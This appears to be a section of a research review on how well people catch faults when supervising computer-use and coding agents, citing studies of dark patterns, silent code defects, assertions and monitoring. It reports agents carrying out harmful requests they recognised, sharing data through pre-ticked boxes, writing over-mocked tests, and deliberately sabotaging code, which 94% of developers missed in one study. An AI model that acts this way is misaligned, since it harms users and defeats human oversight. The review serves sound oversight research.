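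*SusBench* (2025) planted dark patterns on shopping websites. Of 29 people who did the tasks themselves, 25 believed that the pop-ups, protection plans and offers came from the websites, saying that the designs resembled what they usually saw there. These people were not supervising an agent, but a supervisor who sees the same offer in passing has even less reason to question it.

Some harmful choices also involve no visible action. In the dark patterns study, two agents noted that the box for sharing data was already ticked and left it alone because it needed no click. They then agreed to share the data by submitting the form. A log would show only something like "Submitted the form", and a live view would show only a click. A better entry would be "Submitted the form and agreed to share your data; the box was ticked in advance".

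The evidence may also be on a page the agent never opens. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the fact that made a request harmful was in an email that the agent didn't need for the task. In one set of runs, agents opened the email 0% of the time and carried out the harmful request 98.7% of the time. In another, they opened it 6% of the time and carried out the request 92.7% of the time. DeepSeek's 1017 build, with thinking on, opened the email in 48% of runs. It carried out the request 14% of the time when it had read the email, compared with 88% when it had not. A user watching the live view sees only the pages the agent visits, so watching closely would not have revealed the problem when the agent left the email unopened.

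In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the link could also arise without any learning, because people who overlook a failure won't report having experienced it.

Asking the agent to point out risky moments works only if the agent recognises the risk. Microsoft's prerelease documentation for human supervision describes a computer-using agent that turns to a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information. But in the dark patterns study, none of the six agents explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 patterns, and some went ahead even after recognising one.

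Fixed rules could cover some of these cases by making the harness pause whenever a form creates an account, shares personal data or commits the user to a payment, and list every box that was already ticked. The harness would also need to show the consequence of approving, since people who see an account form as normal will probably approve it. Post-task checks have a similar weakness, because users of Magentic-UI often accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable.

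### How old the agents are

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, and the other agents in the dark patterns study ran on models from the same period or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents' success rates are out of date, and so are the supervised results, because they depend on what Operator did. A newer agent that avoids 15 of the 16 patterns would raise the supervised average even if people noticed no more than they did in the study.

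The problems with attention probably depend less on the model. An interface with two panels will still divide people's attention, and an agent's choice will still draw attention away from the alternatives. A faster agent would leave less time to look, and a more reliable one would make unwanted actions rarer. If people miss rare faults more often, as they do in visual search, users of a more reliable agent could catch a smaller share of its unwanted actions, even if the total harm falls.

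Newer agents can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that agents from 2026 could recognise a harm and still carry it out, much like the older agents that saw the ticked box. Results varied widely between models, so a finding about one agent may not hold for another of the same age.

Chen and colleagues' study dates from April 2026, and the rate of problematic actions it found depends on the agent they used. Plans may help less with newer agents if those agents make fewer mistakes without one, or more if they follow plans more faithfully. People's ability to correct what they see depends more on the interface and on how routine the action looks than on the agent.

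A researcher played the agent in Apple's study, so the study didn't depend on a model that could become outdated. But the researcher moved the mouse at a human pace and was easier to follow than an agent that fills in a form almost instantly. People who have since watched agents complete hundreds of tasks correctly may also monitor them even less than the participants expected to.

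## How well developers catch faults in a coding agent's work

Missed faults are easier to study with coding agents than with computer-use agents, because a researcher can plant a defect in a program and then run it to check whether the defect is still there. Developers also have automatic tests, a safeguard that people supervising an online purchase usually lack. Experiments so far suggest that developers deal well with faults that make a test fail but miss many of the others.

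### Six small programs

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, each of the 36 participants had an agent write six Python functions for a business that runs classes. The agent edited the code file directly. Participants could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could submit a function only after it passed a set of hidden checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

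Each participant received six functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect but passed the checks, and two had a visible failure, meaning that the checks failed and a comment described the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one function of each kind per round. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The last column shows their average confidence that their solution met all the requirements.

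| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timetable | Merges back-to-back classes that should stay separate | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
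| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The timetable defect may have been the hardest to catch because its output looks reasonable. If one class runs from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 in the same room, the function returns a single booking from 9 to 11, and the room is in use the whole time.

### Three ways to miss a refund

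The billing function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignores both refunds and cancelled charges. If a member pays 50 euros for a class and later gets a full refund, the total should be 0, but the function returns 50.

To catch this defect, a developer first has to identify what could fail. A developer can rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check the code" without any idea of what might be wrong, but these checks won't necessarily expose the defect. Someone who goes back to the requirements might notice that there are three kinds of charge and decide to test each one.

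The developer then has to produce evidence that could expose the defect, either by testing a refund or by reading the code that processes refunds. A test with a cancelled charge is sensible, but it would miss the defect because the function handles cancelled charges correctly.

Finally, the developer has to read that evidence correctly. The function returns 50 without an error message, so the developer must know that the answer should be 0. A developer who thinks the total includes everything the member has ever paid would see nothing wrong.

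The published counts show where participants stopped in the 43 tasks with a silent defect that they did not fix:

| Where the checking stopped | Tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | 14% |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | 53% |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 | 12% |
| Produced the right evidence but misread it | 5 | 12% |
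| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 9% |

In more than half of the cases where participants missed a fault, they did some extra checking but had no particular fault in mind. Telling people to check more carefully is therefore unlikely to help much unless they also learn what to check. One participant who did have a fault in mind noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case. They tried a mixed-case input, and the function failed.

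### Confidence and effort

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so it was almost no help in identifying mistakes. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate in the second round.

Time on task differed much more than confidence did between caught defects (10.8 minutes) and missed ones (5.8 minutes). Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People may therefore have some sense of when they have checked less than usual, even if they feel sure of the result. But they gave these ratings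 after the task, so finding a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

### Better checks in the second round

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. More of them also tested a risk specific to the task (63%, up from 50%), though that difference could be due to chance.

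A little feedback may therefore have helped a lot, but every participant received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice. The results also showed participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Developers at work rarely learn this within the hour, and may never connect a customer's complaint about a refund with a change they accepted a month earlier.

### After a visible failure

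Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The experiment tested whether visible failures have this effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more careful but that a single success may be enough to undo this.

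The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the evidence is fragile. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The published figures also don't quite agree. Participants reportedly fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its result is 2 of 11. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, which is too often to be convincing.

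The result is also lower than the explanation predicts. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had simply worn off, the smaller group's rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The six people in that group may have been unusually poor at these tasks, or unlucky. The researchers call the result suggestive.

### Skill and experience

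Participants who rated their Python skills higher fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, but only six people called themselves beginners and seven advanced. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, and people who often gave agents long tasks were no more thorough or successful than the others. This is one reason to doubt that the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt their agents more often also catch more faults.

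A larger experiment found no effect of skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. A developer might use one to check that a total is never negative.

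| Assertion | Judged correctly | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 74% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

d′, a measure of how well people told incorrect assertions from correct ones, is only about 0.6 if rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit. Confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. Programming experience, knowledge of Python, practice in writing assertions and use of language models all failed to predict accuracy.

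In the hardest case, a function returned the items that two lists had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion compared this result with every matching item in the first list, so it failed whenever that list contained a matching item twice. Only 10% of people shown this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those shown a correct one for the same function recognised it as right.

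The two experiments' results may differ because they tested different abilities. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code and had to think of something worth testing, which experienced programmers may do better. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had to follow a dense line of logic. The skill effect in the smaller study may also have been partly due to chance.

How people reason may matter more than how long they have programmed. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. The programmers were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38. But intuition may not have caused the errors, since people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard to follow.

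Agents can also make a lack of skill harder to see. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe using either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only general syntax help. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. Using the agent also didn't make people more accurate when they later had to extend the code without it. A manager who judged these novices by their first program would have no reason to think they were less able to review it.

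### What passing tests do to attention

Many developers stop checking once the tests pass. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran the tests and the compulsory checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." An interviewee said they didn't review much of an agent's work unless something wasn't working. Scientists seem to have similar habits. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% of respondents described checking generated code by running it and 19% by reading it.

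This is partly reasonable, because a passing test is evidence. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the tests expose 15 of the faulty ones. Of the 85 changes that pass, five are faulty, so a change that passes has about a 6% chance of being faulty, down from 20%. But the tests can't detect the faults in those five, so running the same tests again won't help. The developer would do better to check what the tests don't cover.

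Passing the checks was much weaker evidence of correctness in the experiment, where half of the agent's first attempts that passed were defective. Participants could not have known this proportion at the start, but they knew that the checks were incomplete. They were still confident that the code was correct in most of the cases where they missed a defect.

Running code can also take the place of reading it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 programming students used a tool that suggested one line at a time and sometimes deliberately suggested a wrong one, such as one that counted down instead of up. Students who ran their code more often tended to accept more of the wrong lines and spend less time on each suggestion, so some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. That can work for a short exercise in which the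 tests cover everything. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keypress also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73), partly because anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the wrong ones too.

Tests are even weaker evidence when the agent writes them. Moran (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by coding agents in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. Agents added or changed tests in about half of the pull requests that changed the program's code. When they did, their tests increased the share of changed code that was tested in only 36% of the Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones. Existing tests may already have covered the changed code in some of the others. But code counts as covered if a test merely runs it, so a test can cover the code that calculates a refund without checking that the total is right.

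*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents often add mocks to tests, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of a system. For example, a test might use a pretend payment service that accepts every request, so the test would pass even if the real service rejected them all.

Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study accepted half of the incorrect test assertions, which is discouraging for some developers' hope of reviewing tests instead of code because there is less to read. Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions made programmers less accurate than exact explanations did. Programmers were also more confident with these incomplete explanations than with none.

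Ordinary tests can miss security flaws, because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines real coding sessions and finds that commits (saved sets of changes) that relied almost entirely on the agent introduced vulnerabilities at roughly 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. A scanning program identified the vulnerabilities, so some may be false alarms, and part of the gap may arise because people give agents different kinds of work. Agents in these sessions rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output.

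### Deliberate sabotage

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tests whether developers notice when an agent deliberately sabotages their work. The 107 developers worked with agents for about five hours each, far longer than in the other experiments. Without an automatic monitor, 94% missed the sabotage. When a monitor warned them about it, 56% still accepted the harmful code. The paper attributes the misses partly to developers barely reviewing the code and trusting the agents too much.

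The 56% figure is much less certain than the 94% figure. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter article about the study, the 94% is based on 83 of 88 sessions, but the 56% is based on only 9 of 16. With only 16 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%.

The researchers elicited the sabotage, so the study does not measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use. They also tested only one application, and results could differ for another program or kind of harm. The miss rate was higher than the 61% for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, the sabotage study had longer sessions, and its developers had not just seen a list of their own mistakes.

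A warning is also easier to ignore than a failed check. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could not hand in a function until the checks passed, but these developers could read the warning and accept the code anyway. Repeated warnings may also lose their effect, as approval prompts seem to.

General notices may help even less. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four pull requests while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but some of it was labeled as written by a language model. The label made reviewers spend more time on the code, but they didn't examine it more thoroughly. Such a label gives reviewers a reason to worry but doesn't identify a particular fault to look for.

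### Where people did well

Students were very good at repairing faults once a test had failed. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C programming course. The students asked a model for code, and whenever its code was correct, software tried to replace it with a slightly wrong version. Typical changes started a counter at the wrong number or ran a loop once too often. The course had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them that something was wrong.

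Of the students who edited the code themselves when they first met a fault of this kind, 92% got it to pass the tests without asking the model again. Half of the edits changed four characters or fewer. Beginners can fix small defects like these, many of which were no more complicated than the ones that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed. But the students knew from the tests that the code was faulty, so the result is weak evidence that they would have found the faults without help.

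Reviewers can also find problems in code that has passed its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by coding agents. The maintainers knew that the code had to pass automatic tests but not whether a person or an agent had written it. They would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not solving the problem.

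Nobody knew how many faults the changes contained, so this isn't a detection rate. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, so some rejections were probably matters of taste. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, the maintainers looked beyond whether the tests passed. They knew their projects well, and reviewing was their only task. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. Most developers who use an agent, by contrast, want to finish something else, and reviewing delays it.

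Few companies can pay for that much attention to every change. It would be cheaper to turn more silent defects into visible failures, or at least show developers where a silent defect could be. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could explain what a passing check establishes and highlight requirements that no test covers. For the billing function, the display might read "Checks passed; no test includes a refund". That would take the developer past the stage where most of the misses occurred, though they would still have to know what the total should be.

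None of these studies tested such a display. The software should take the list of requirements from the user's request, since an agent that left out refunds once could also leave them out of the list.
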